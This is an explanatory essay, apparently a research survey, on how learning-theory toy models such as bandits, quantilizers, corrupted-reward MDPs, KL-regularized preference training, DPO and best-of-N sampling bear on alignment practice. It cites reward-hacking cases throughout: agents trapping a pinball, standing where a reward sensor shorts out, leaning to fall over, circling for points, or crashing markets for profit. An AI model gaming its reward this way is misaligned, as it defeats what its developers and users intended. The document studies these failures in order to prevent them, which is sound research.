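# What formal learning-theory toy models have contributed to alignment practice

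## How learning theory turns a safety problem into mathematics

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies what a learning algorithm can guarantee about how much data it will need and how many mistakes it will make. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Since about 2015, some researchers have tried to connect the two by stating safety problems as toy models, which are deliberately simplified mathematical settings where a problem can be stated exactly and settled by proof. A toy model of an AI system that games its score may have only a few actions, a payoff for each, and no neural network.

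A result proved about a toy model transfers only if it changes, predicts or explains something in real deep learning systems. Judging whether it has done so requires some vocabulary, most of which predates worries about AI.

### Four settings for a learner

A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions ("arms") and observes only that action's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. The site shows each visitor one of several headlines, and the visitor clicks or doesn't. Nobody learns whether that visitor would have clicked on a different headline, so the site has to show some visitors headlines that look worse, in case those headlines are better. Medical trials were the original application, with treatments as the arms.

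In a bandit, nothing the site shows today changes tomorrow's visitors. Where actions have lasting effects, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. For example, a delivery robot might have to get past a staircase. The long way round earns 1 point a trip at no risk. The short way earns 2 points, but after each such trip there is a 1% chance that the robot falls and breaks permanently. The broken state is a trap, meaning a state or action whose harm nobody can undo. Over 1,000 trips, the short way earns about 200 points on average, against 1,000 for the long way. Over 50 trips, though, the short way earns about 79 points on average, against 50 for the long way, and the robot has a 60% chance of coming through unharmed. A trial of 50 trips would therefore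 favour the wrong policy, or rule for choosing actions.

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", leaves decisions out and concerns prediction from a batch of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *A Gentle Start*, introduce it with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and must learn to predict which ones in the market are tasty. Suppose the newcomer tastes a random sample and then picks any rule about colour and softness that fits every papaya so far. If there are |H| candidate rules and one of them is perfect, it is enough to taste

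m ≥ log(|H|/δ) / ε

papayas. Here ε is the error rate the newcomer will tolerate on future papayas ("approximately correct"), and δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky sample ("probably"). The proof is short. A rule that errs more than a fraction ε of the time fits m random papayas with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the bad rules gives at most |H|·e^(−εm), and that is no more than δ once m reaches the stated size. With a million rules, and 1% for both ε and δ, the newcomer needs 1,843 papayas. With a million million rules the figure rises only to 3,224.

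Online learning drops the assumption that examples come from a fixed source. They arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and the learner must predict each answer before seeing it. For example, suppose a spam filter starts with a million candidate rules, one of them perfect, and always follows the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Each time the filter errs, at least half of the remaining rules were also wrong, so it discards them. Twenty errors would leave less than one rule, but the perfect rule always remains, so the filter makes at most 19 errors, regardless of how many messages arrive or who writes them.

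### Regret, and the one mistake too many

Theorems about bandits and online learning usually measure performance by regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what a chosen reference policy would have earned. In a bandit the reference is normally to play the best arm every time. After T rounds,

Regret = T·μ(best arm) − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

where μ(a) is the average payoff of arm a and aₜ is the arm that the learner chose in round t. If 5% of visitors click on one headline and 3% on another, a site that shows each to half of 10,000 visitors expects 400 clicks when it could have had 500. Its regret is 100.

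Even a crude strategy does well by this measure. The site shows each headline N times, then sticks with whichever has the better record. If N is too small, the site may settle on the wrong headline, and if N is too large, it wastes visitors on the worse one. Slivkins balances these risks by letting N grow roughly as T^(2/3), and total regret then grows at roughly the same rate. Regret per visitor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so a site with a thousand times the traffic loses about a tenth as much per visitor. Regret is called sublinear when, as here, the average per step goes to zero.

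A news site can tolerate a growing total of mistakes if the average per step keeps falling, but a surgical robot may not be able to. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T steps while the reference policy makes none. Over 10,000 steps that is 100 mistakes, or 1% on average. Over a million steps it is 1,000 mistakes, or 0.1%, a tenfold improvement by the usual measure. But if each mistake carries an independent 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is 63% in the shorter run and above 99.99% in the longer. This is why Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as well as the average, and let the learner consult a trusted mentor to achieve it.

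In an early forum post, *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, Jessica Taylor made the related complaint that a bound on the number of errors does not limit when they occur, so one may fall on a pivotal decision. The spam filter's 19 errors could include the only message that mattered. Taylor considered addressing this with active learning, in which the learner looks for inputs on which its remaining hypotheses disagree and asks a person for the answer. If each question rules out half the remaining hypotheses, 20 questions are enough for a million. But if each wrong hypothesis differs from the truth only on some odd input of its own, each question rules out just one, and the learner may need nearly a million questions. Taylor regarded this as a serious problem and did not claim to know a solution.

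*Learning Theory*, a later research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raises the same worry as the post. It points out that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, which still allows single errors.

### Assumptions that safety strains

Most of these guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone. Plaut and colleagues describe the forms this assumption takes. In the standard online model, the learner's actions have no permanent effect on its surroundings. In online reinforcement learning (learning by trial from rewards, usually in an MDP), actions can have lasting effects, but theorists typically assume either that all of these can be reversed or that the learner starts afresh after each episode. The assumption is hard to give up. Suppose the delivery robot faces two unmarked doors, one of which opens onto the staircase, and knows nothing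 else. Whatever rule it uses, there is a possible building in which it picks the wrong door at least half the time, and it learns of the mistake too late to benefit. No algorithm can avoid this without outside information, such as a map or someone to ask.

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. For a learner that predicts a number, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) define this exactly in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* as the requirement that the class it searches contains the function that returns the true average outcome for each input. The papaya and spam results both relied on a similar assumption. Theorists can prove guarantees without it, but the learner then needs more data. For a finite class and a general bounded loss, the excess error falls as √(log|H|/m) instead of log|H|/m, so reaching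 a target of 1% takes roughly a hundred times as much data. The guarantee also limits only how much worse the learner is than the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 30% of the time, a learner within one percentage point of it can still be wrong 31% of the time.

The realizability assumption is awkward for safety because the environment includes people, institutions and other computers, and is far more complicated than any model an agent could hold of it. The agent may also have to learn what somebody wants, and nobody has shown that a given class of functions contains that. Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that tries to do without realizability, has the learner plan against a credal set (a closed convex set of probability distributions) rather than rely on any single distribution.

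The guarantee also assumes that deployment resembles training. In the papaya example, it covers future papayas from the same market but not papayas from another island. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures come from such changes between training and deployment, and that these changes are inevitable in general settings. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a cow detector that learned from pictures of cows on grass and fails on a cow standing on sand.

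Their other example is more troubling because nothing about the world changes in it. A driving system learns to predict what human drivers do. Model A is slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads and much worse at rare hazards. In an invented case, hazards make up one moment in 10,000, and A beats B by 0.01 units of log loss (the penalty for giving the true outcome a low probability) at every routine moment. At hazards, A gives the correct evasive move a probability of 50%, while B gives it 99%. A's advantage at routine moments then outweighs its deficit at hazards by nearly 150 to 1 in the average. Training on that average selects A, even though it hits the obstacle half the time, and a valid PAC guarantee would certify A's low average loss.

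Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua respond by sampling requirements as well as situations. In their Aligned-PAC framework, each requirement has its own loss function, distribution of situations and pass mark, and the aim is to fail as few requirements as possible. Good lane-keeping therefore cannot make up for failing to handle hazards. An evaluator draws requirements at random and tests a finished model on each. By the framework's formula, if a model passes 922 requirements with 35 fresh examples apiece, the evaluator can certify that it misses at most 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. A model that falls short of this standard would pass at most 1% of the time. The framework makes explicit that someone must still write down a population of requirements that covers what people care about, a problem Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open.

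### Proxies, and the distance from a base policy

The car's imitation score is a proxy reward, a measurable score that developers optimize in place of what they want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the alignment problem as the gap between a proxy and the true objective. This gap can disappear in tasks like theorem proving, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. It remains in ordinary programming, because code can pass every supplied test and still fail on an untested input.

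Optimization against a proxy seldom starts from nothing. It starts from a base policy, meaning the reference behaviour, such as human demonstrations or an existing language model. In language-model work, as *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes, the base policy usually comes from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). A natural precaution is to limit how far the optimized policy moves from the base, and for that one needs a measure of distance. The common choice is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For a new policy P and a base policy Q,

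KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log[P(y)/Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the proxy reward during training.

Suppose a base policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and training raises the probability of "yes" to 90%. The divergence of the new policy from the base policy is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence isn't an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions. If the new policy ever gives a response that the base policy never gives, the divergence is infinite.

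KL divergence is also an average, so it has the same weakness as the averages in the driving example. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the trained model gives it once in a hundred, the harmful answer has become 10,000 times more likely. Yet the divergence is only 0.08, less than a quarter of the divergence caused by the harmless shift towards "yes".

### What would count as a contribution

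A toy model can be useful to people who build AI systems in at least five ways, and each requires different evidence. The easiest to verify is a method that practitioners adopt. Foster and Rakhlin document a good example from outside safety. SquareCB is an algorithm for contextual bandits, where the learner has some information about each visitor before choosing an action. It fits an ordinary prediction model to past payoffs, then gives each action a lower probability the further its predicted payoff falls below the highest prediction. SquareCB came out of work on regret bounds and now ships in Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library, with documented deployments at Uber, Adyen and Expedia. A claim of adoption in alignment should be supported by the same kind of evidence, a named system and documents that trace its code back to the theorem.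 Foster and Rakhlin make no such claim for reinforcement learning over many steps, where they consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice.

A toy model has made a confirmed prediction only if someone derived a claim about real systems from it before the experiment, and the experiment could have proved the claim wrong. Much of learning theory does badly by this standard. An image classifier with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each is one of 2^800,000,000 possible networks, and for 10% error the papaya formula gives a requirement of about 5.5 billion examples. Classifiers of that size work well with about a million, so the bound is true but predicts almost nothing. More refined measures of complexity exist, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that these too often give bounds too loose to explain how modern networks generalize.

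An explanation of a known failure is hard to establish, because several stories will usually fit a failure that has already happened. UK AISI considers most current explanations of why language models break down on unfamiliar inputs to be post-hoc stories of this kind. To do better, researchers would have to find the toy model's mechanism in the real system and show that weakening it reduces the failure.

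Impossibility results can help by stopping researchers from attempting what can't be done. Plaut and colleagues prove one about learners that seldom consult their mentor, then add assumptions under which asking for help does work. Evidence that such a theorem affected practice would be a team that dropped or changed a project and cited the theorem as its reason. It also matters whether the theorem's assumptions hold, because a worst-case result covers all conceivable environments, and the actual ones may be easier.

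The loosest kind of contribution is a vocabulary or a research agenda. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out key problems and directions for a programme of this type. UK AISI cites Kosoy's work when it lists, as an open question, how to get guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware. The citation is good evidence that Kosoy's work has influenced what researchers are encouraged to study, but it is no evidence that anyone has trained a model differently. The wording of the question suggests that such a change may be far off.

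In all five cases, resemblance alone does not establish influence. Slivkins mentions in his preface that another large book on bandits, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, was about to appear, and that the two books had evolved "simultaneously and independently" over two or three years. Someone comparing the tables of contents could easily have inferred borrowing. The risk of this mistake is greater between theory and engineering, because both took KL divergence from the same older mathematics, so theorists and engineers will tend to write similar formulas whether or not they read each other's work. Dates can rule out influence, while citations, shared code or a developer's own account can support it. A theorem may still explain why a method works even if practitioners developed the method without it.

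## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better actions

A proxy reward can be most misleading where it is highest, because an action may earn the top score through something the designers forgot to count. *New paper*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the work of its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. In 2015, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among the better actions instead of taking the one with the highest score.

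### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer takes a base policy, a proxy reward and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions that the base policy might take by proxy reward and keeps them, starting from the highest, until their combined probability under the base policy reaches q. If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability that fits. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it kept. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the base policy might take.

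Suppose the base policy models how human traders behave, and four plans have the following profits and true values, in thousands of dollars. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Profit (proxy) | True value | Base policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off a crash and bet on it | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Research undervalued companies | 8 | 8 | 7.99% | 79.9% | 99% | 0% |
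| Buy an index fund | 5 | 5 | 32% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave the money in the bank | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average true value | | | 2.7 | 6.4 | −2.1 | −1,000 |

The human traders set off a crash in one decision out of 10,000. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in one out of 100, and the maximizer does so every time.

In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base policy. An action that survives the cut keeps at most its base probability B(a). The surviving probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer has to divide each of them by q to make the total 1. Its own probability for the action, Q(a), is therefore at most B(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

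Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. That is a factor of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The attraction of this result is that the designers don't have to know what c measures. They only have to believe that the base policy's average cost would still be tolerable after multiplying it by 1/q.

The same cap applies to good actions. If the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. The method can make a competent base policy more reliable, but it can't help much when the base policy almost never succeeds. The bottom row of the table shows that q can also be too small. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the average profit but lowers the average true value, because the rare crash then outweighs the agent's gains from better research.

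Taylor also proved that no other strategy earns a higher expected proxy reward under the same restriction. Suppose the designers require that, for every possible non-negative cost, the agent's expected cost be at most 1/q times the base policy's. The whole cost might fall on a single action, so an acceptable strategy can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. A quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward within these limits because it gives the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

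The argument counts against the more familiar compromise of maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy reward and a bonus for resembling human demonstrations. In the February 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey points out that such an agent still tends to settle on one fixed action. When the possible actions form a continuum, the base policy gives any single action zero probability, so nothing limits the harm the chosen action might do. A KL penalty on the agent's whole distribution prevents that failure, but it limits only an average over actions, whereas the quantilizer limits every action.

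### Hidden losses and hidden gains

How much the guarantee is worth depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines a robust reward problem, in which the true performance of an action is

U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

Here U is the explicit reward that the agent receives, and I is an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. The agent also has a distribution D of human demonstrations. Carey assumes that the average of I over D is at least −k, for some known k. The reasoning is that people may forget to mention a danger but will still mostly avoid it.

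If the implicit reward is never positive but can be arbitrarily negative, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. For the right choice of q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. In the trading example, k is 0.2 because a hidden loss of 2,000 occurs with probability 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.1, the average profit is 8.4 and the guarantee is 8.4 − 2 = 6.4. This matches the table exactly because the invented example puts all the hidden loss on the top-ranked plan.

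This can fail when the proxy omits gains as well as losses. Suppose half of the demonstrators' actions bring a gain of 100 that the proxy doesn't count, and the other half bring an uncounted loss of 100. These average to zero, so k is zero. But if the proxy ranks the losing half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses 100 every time. MIRI acknowledges this problem, noting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

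Carey works out how the best strategy changes with the limits on hidden gains and losses. If hidden gains can't exceed c, the quantilizer's guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q. If neither gains nor losses are limited, only imitating the demonstrations gives any guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization, depending on the numbers, and never from anything in between.

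So Taylor's theorem assumes that whatever the proxy omits can only do harm. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey doubts that this holds for a fully autonomous agent, whose actions might have enormous effects, good or bad, long afterwards. It could hold for some narrower tasks, but quantilization suits these only if doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, and if people have put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations. The agent must also not make rare and unseen benefits any rarer, and the proxy must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. Carey considered it an open question, requiring experiments, whether any important task meets all these conditions.

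### Why many small choices are more dangerous than one

The theorem covers a single choice. An agent that acts many times could rank whole plans and quantilize once, but there are usually far too many plans to rank. If it quantilizes each step separately instead, the bound compounds.

Suppose only one exact sequence of 20 yes-or-no decisions leads to disaster, and the base policy makes each decision by tossing a coin. The base policy produces that sequence once in 2^20 runs on average, or about once in a million. Quantilizing whole plans with q = 0.5 at most doubles that risk. But an agent that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.5 always picks the higher-scoring answer, so disaster is certain if the proxy favours the fatal sequence. In general, quantilizing each of n steps separately raises the limit on how much the risk can be multiplied from 1/q to (1/q)^n.

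The compounding goes away if harm simply adds up, with the cost of each step depending on that step alone. Each step's expected cost then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. Vanessa Kosoy used an assumption of this sort to extend quantilization to finite Markov decision processes, in work from April 2018 that appears in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a forum's index of posts on the subject. Kosoy attaches an unknown penalty to each state and assumes that the base policy σ incurs an average penalty of at most 1. The "quantilal" policy is the policy π that maximizes

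(average reward of π) − η · maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

where Z_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, counting earlier steps more heavily, and η sets how much the penalty matters. The ratio appears because the worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown the most.

Kosoy showed that an algorithm can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision process, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the result assumes that the agent already knows the decision process and that each harm belongs to a single state. To cover the disaster with 20 decisions, each state would have to record all the decisions so far, which would require more than two million states.

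*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies decision processes in which some states report a false reward. One of its examples is a household robot whose reward sensor gets wet in the shower, shorts out and then gives the maximum reading, so the robot learns to stand there. The paper's simplest quantilizing agent explores until it has seen every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and stays there.

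Suppose a fraction p of the states is corrupt, and good states are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold δ. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most p/(1 − δ), and otherwise earns at least δ per step. Setting δ to 1 − √p guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √p)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have regret close to 1, as can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

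The proof assumes that there are no traps and that the agent can remain in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is rarely true outside bandits and toy problems. Sampling from high-scoring policies instead of high-scoring states would remove these assumptions, but it fails if many routes lead to the shower, because the agent then picks a random route there. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general agent whose candidate policies must draw their reward from different states. To find such policies, the agent has to evaluate every fixed policy, and even a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves has about 3 × 10^17 of them. They call the definition "unsuitable for practical implementation". Their bound for this agent is also often weak, since an agent that has to travel between good states spends little time in any of them.

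They also ran a test on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which reports a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9 each. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, was stuck on the corrupt tile and received a true reward of 0.03 or less per step. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, although runs varied widely. With one goal tile, its average ranged from 0.38 down to 0.05 depending on the threshold δ, which should have made no difference. The remaining tiles give only 0.1, so all three thresholds tested (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) select the same two tiles, the corrupt one and the goal, and choosing between them with equal probability would average about 0.45. The shortfall probably comes from how the agent was programmed and not from the theory.

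### Carey's three games

Carey moved from grids to neural networks and human demonstrations. In each of the three environments, all standard games or simulations, Carey gave the agent a flawed score and recorded its true performance separately.

| Environment | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True performance | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
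| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations by hand and shared the work on Hopper with a student volunteer. The paper's counts for the two Hopper players, 1,462 and 2,273, add to 3,735, so one of the figures is wrong. The pinball games came from an existing collection of recordings of people playing Atari.

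For each environment, Carey compared three kinds of agent. The optimizer was a reinforcement learning system that trained on the proxy reward. The imitator was a neural network that learned to copy all the demonstrations. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained the same kind of network to copy only those. Carey reported results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

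In all three environments, the optimizers gamed the proxy, earning high explicit reward but low true performance, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers clearly beat the imitators only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". It does outperform optimizers, but it doesn't outperform imitation in two of the three environments. Imitation is the more demanding comparison because it is simpler than quantilization and already avoids most of the gaming. The extra step of ranking demonstrations by a flawed score is justified only if it improves on imitation.

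The pattern of success also doesn't follow the theory. Quantilization did best in Hopper, but Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one environment of the three where hidden reward can never be positive. Carey attributes the Hopper result to copying better demonstrations. Human players who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so picking the top 1% by lean selected skilled play. As in the situation Taylor had in mind, the proxy was a decent guide among human demonstrations and a terrible one outside them, but the gain came from filtering the data, not from the worst-case bound.

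Small samples may account for some of the disappointing results. One per cent of the Hopper demonstrations is about 38 episodes, but for Mountain Car it is nine and for Video Pinball about four, and a network trained on so few games may simply play badly. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer, so its performance can fall below the guarantee. These results don't refute the theorem, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but doesn't predict which method will usually do best. However, a developer who used the theorem to decide where to try quantilization would have chosen pinball, despite the poor result there.

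### Trusting the base policy

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's risk to 1/q times the base policy's risk, so its strength depends on how safe the base policy is. If people (or a model of them) would cause a disaster in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it every time. MIRI says the method depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution.

A language model that imitates human writing is an obvious candidate for the base policy. Someone could ask it to describe how a good person would carry out a task, and then quantilize over its answers. But some people whose writing fits that request only think of themselves as good, and the model may imitate one of them. Defenders of quantilization reply that it is supposed to let designers who already trust their base policy optimize somewhat, with a known increase in risk, and that it was never meant to make an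 unsafe model safe.

That is a fair reply, but it leaves the designers with a hard measurement problem. Suppose they want to use q = 0.01 and keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000. The base policy's chance of disaster must then be below 1 in a million. To establish this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about three million independent trials that resemble real use, with no disasters.

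Other critics doubt that moderating a bad goal makes it much safer. A system whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips could still come into serious conflict with people who wanted to switch it off. This is a strong objection to satisficing, where an agent accepts any action that scores well enough, because building a maximizer is one very effective way to score well enough.

MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid this objection because the base policy's probability of taking an action limits how likely a quantilizer is to take it. If human planners would seize control of resources in one case out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most one out of 10,000, however well the plan scores. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximizer, as long as the base policy would rarely do so. If people routinely hand over their tasks to powerful optimizers, that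 condition no longer holds and the argument is much weaker.

It is also possible that nearly all the top-scoring actions are harmful. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent found that it could score about 20% more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by winning the race. They expect that a quantilizer could give up around 20% of the score and choose from a large range of winning routes. This could work because honest play scored almost as well as cheating and there were many ways to play honestly. If high scores came only from cheating, no value of q would work well, because a small q would select cheating and a large q would select mediocre play.

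### Quantilizers and language models

In principle, a language model is easy to quantilize. A developer could sample a few hundred answers, score them with a reward model, and return one at random from the top few per cent. Developers can also sample N answers and return the one that scores best. This is simpler and has a matching bound, because no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original model.

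Published experiments that apply quantilization itself to language models are hard to find, including in 2025 and 2026. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and its index lists no language-model experiments from those two years. The clearest use in deep learning dates from 2017. Carey writes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered quantilization independently of Taylor, as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. Their proxy was the performance that the model predicted.

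Some newer fine-tuning methods come close to quantilization. They score each answer by its percentile among the base model's answers and train the model to raise that percentile. If training also subtracts β times the KL divergence from the base model, a short calculation shows that, when β is small, the ideal result makes no answer more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the base model. This is nearly the cap of a quantilizer with q = β, though the similarity doesn't show that anyone borrowed the idea.

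*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) begins from a premise much like Taylor's, that a reward model may be accurate only on typical samples from the language model. Its method subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, and picks the answer with the highest remaining score. This is a form of pessimism, which means valuing an uncertain option by a low estimate of its worth. Unlike Taylor's method, it requires a working measure of how unusual an answer is. With such a measure, it can exclude a suspicious answer altogether, whereas a quantilizer might still give that answer up to 1/q times as often as the base model would.

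## Preference training and best-of-N sampling as bandit problems

A quantilizer makes a single choice among scored actions, and a language model does something similar when it answers a prompt. The task is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context, each possible answer is an action, and the answer's quality is the payoff. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but nothing outside it changes while it writes, so picking the tokens in sequence amounts to picking a whole answer. This description stops fitting when a model browses the web or runs code partway through, because its environment can then change in response to one choice before it makes the next.

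People can't grade every possible answer, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. They then trained a reward model r so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

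This is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts an even split when two summaries have equal scores, and it predicts that people choose the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time when its lead is 1 and 95% of the time when its lead is 3. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the score minus a KL penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty kept the summaries varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had seen in training. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times as large that was trained only by imitation.

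### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, the aim is to find the policy P that maximizes

Σ P(y)·r(y) − β·KL(P‖B)

where B is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

P_β(y) = B(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ B(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The normalizer Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it as r(y) = β·log[P_β(y)/B(y)] + β·log Z and substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The base policy cancels, leaving

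β·log Z − β·KL(P‖P_β)

Only the second term depends on P. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, P_β is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer 79% of the time, a helpful one 20% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores these 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the best policy gives the plain answer 51% of the time, the helpful one 35% and the flattering one 13%. With β = 0.5, the flattering answer rises to 64%, which is 64 times its original probability. An answer's weight grows exponentially with its score divided by β, so a modest change in the penalty can shift most of the probability to a rare answer with a high score.

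### Direct preference optimization

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged formula to do away with the separate reward model. Their method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). People compare two answers to the same prompt, so β·log Z is the same for both and drops out of the difference:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β·log[P(y₁)/B(y₁)] − β·log[P(y₂)/B(y₂)]

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a prediction of what people will choose, based on the language model's probabilities. Training then adjusts P to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The method is practical because Z cancels out, and nobody could compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer.

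DPO is a strong example of transfer, because the loss that developers minimize comes directly from the solution of the bandit problem. In 2024, Meta used it in training Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI used it in training Tülu 3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still describes learning a reward model, explicitly or implicitly as in DPO, as a typical part of post-training.

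The theory gave practitioners a training method but not a safety guarantee. With β = 0.1, the DPO formula predicts a 90% preference for one answer only if training has multiplied the odds between the two answers by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If a pair of answers appears only once in the data, the loss keeps falling as the odds favoring the winner grow, so the penalty never stops them from growing. Aouad and colleagues note that quality under DPO-style methods can rise and then fall as optimization continues, as it can with explicit reward models.

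### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also sample N answers from a language model and return the one that scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this method, best-of-N sampling, needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied best-of-N sampling to a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering questions. People preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the same version of GPT-3 68% of the time. When that version was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the single answer 58% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling may have done better than reinforcement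 learning because it let the model visit many more websites and judge the results with hindsight.

The proof that no answer becomes more than N times as likely is short. An answer y can win only if it appears among the N draws. Each draw produces it with probability B(y), so the chance that at least one does is no more than N·B(y). Hence

Pr(best-of-N returns y) ≤ N·B(y)

regardless of how the reward model scores it. This is the cap of a quantilizer with q = 1/N, so the same limit on hidden costs applies.

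Within that cap, the two methods behave differently. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks from the top 1% of the base policy's answers. Best-of-100 does so only 63% of the time, because there is a 37% chance that none of its draws lands there. If no answers tie, one that outscores a fraction F of the base policy's answers becomes N·F^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers gives the KL divergence from the base policy:

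log N − (N − 1)/N

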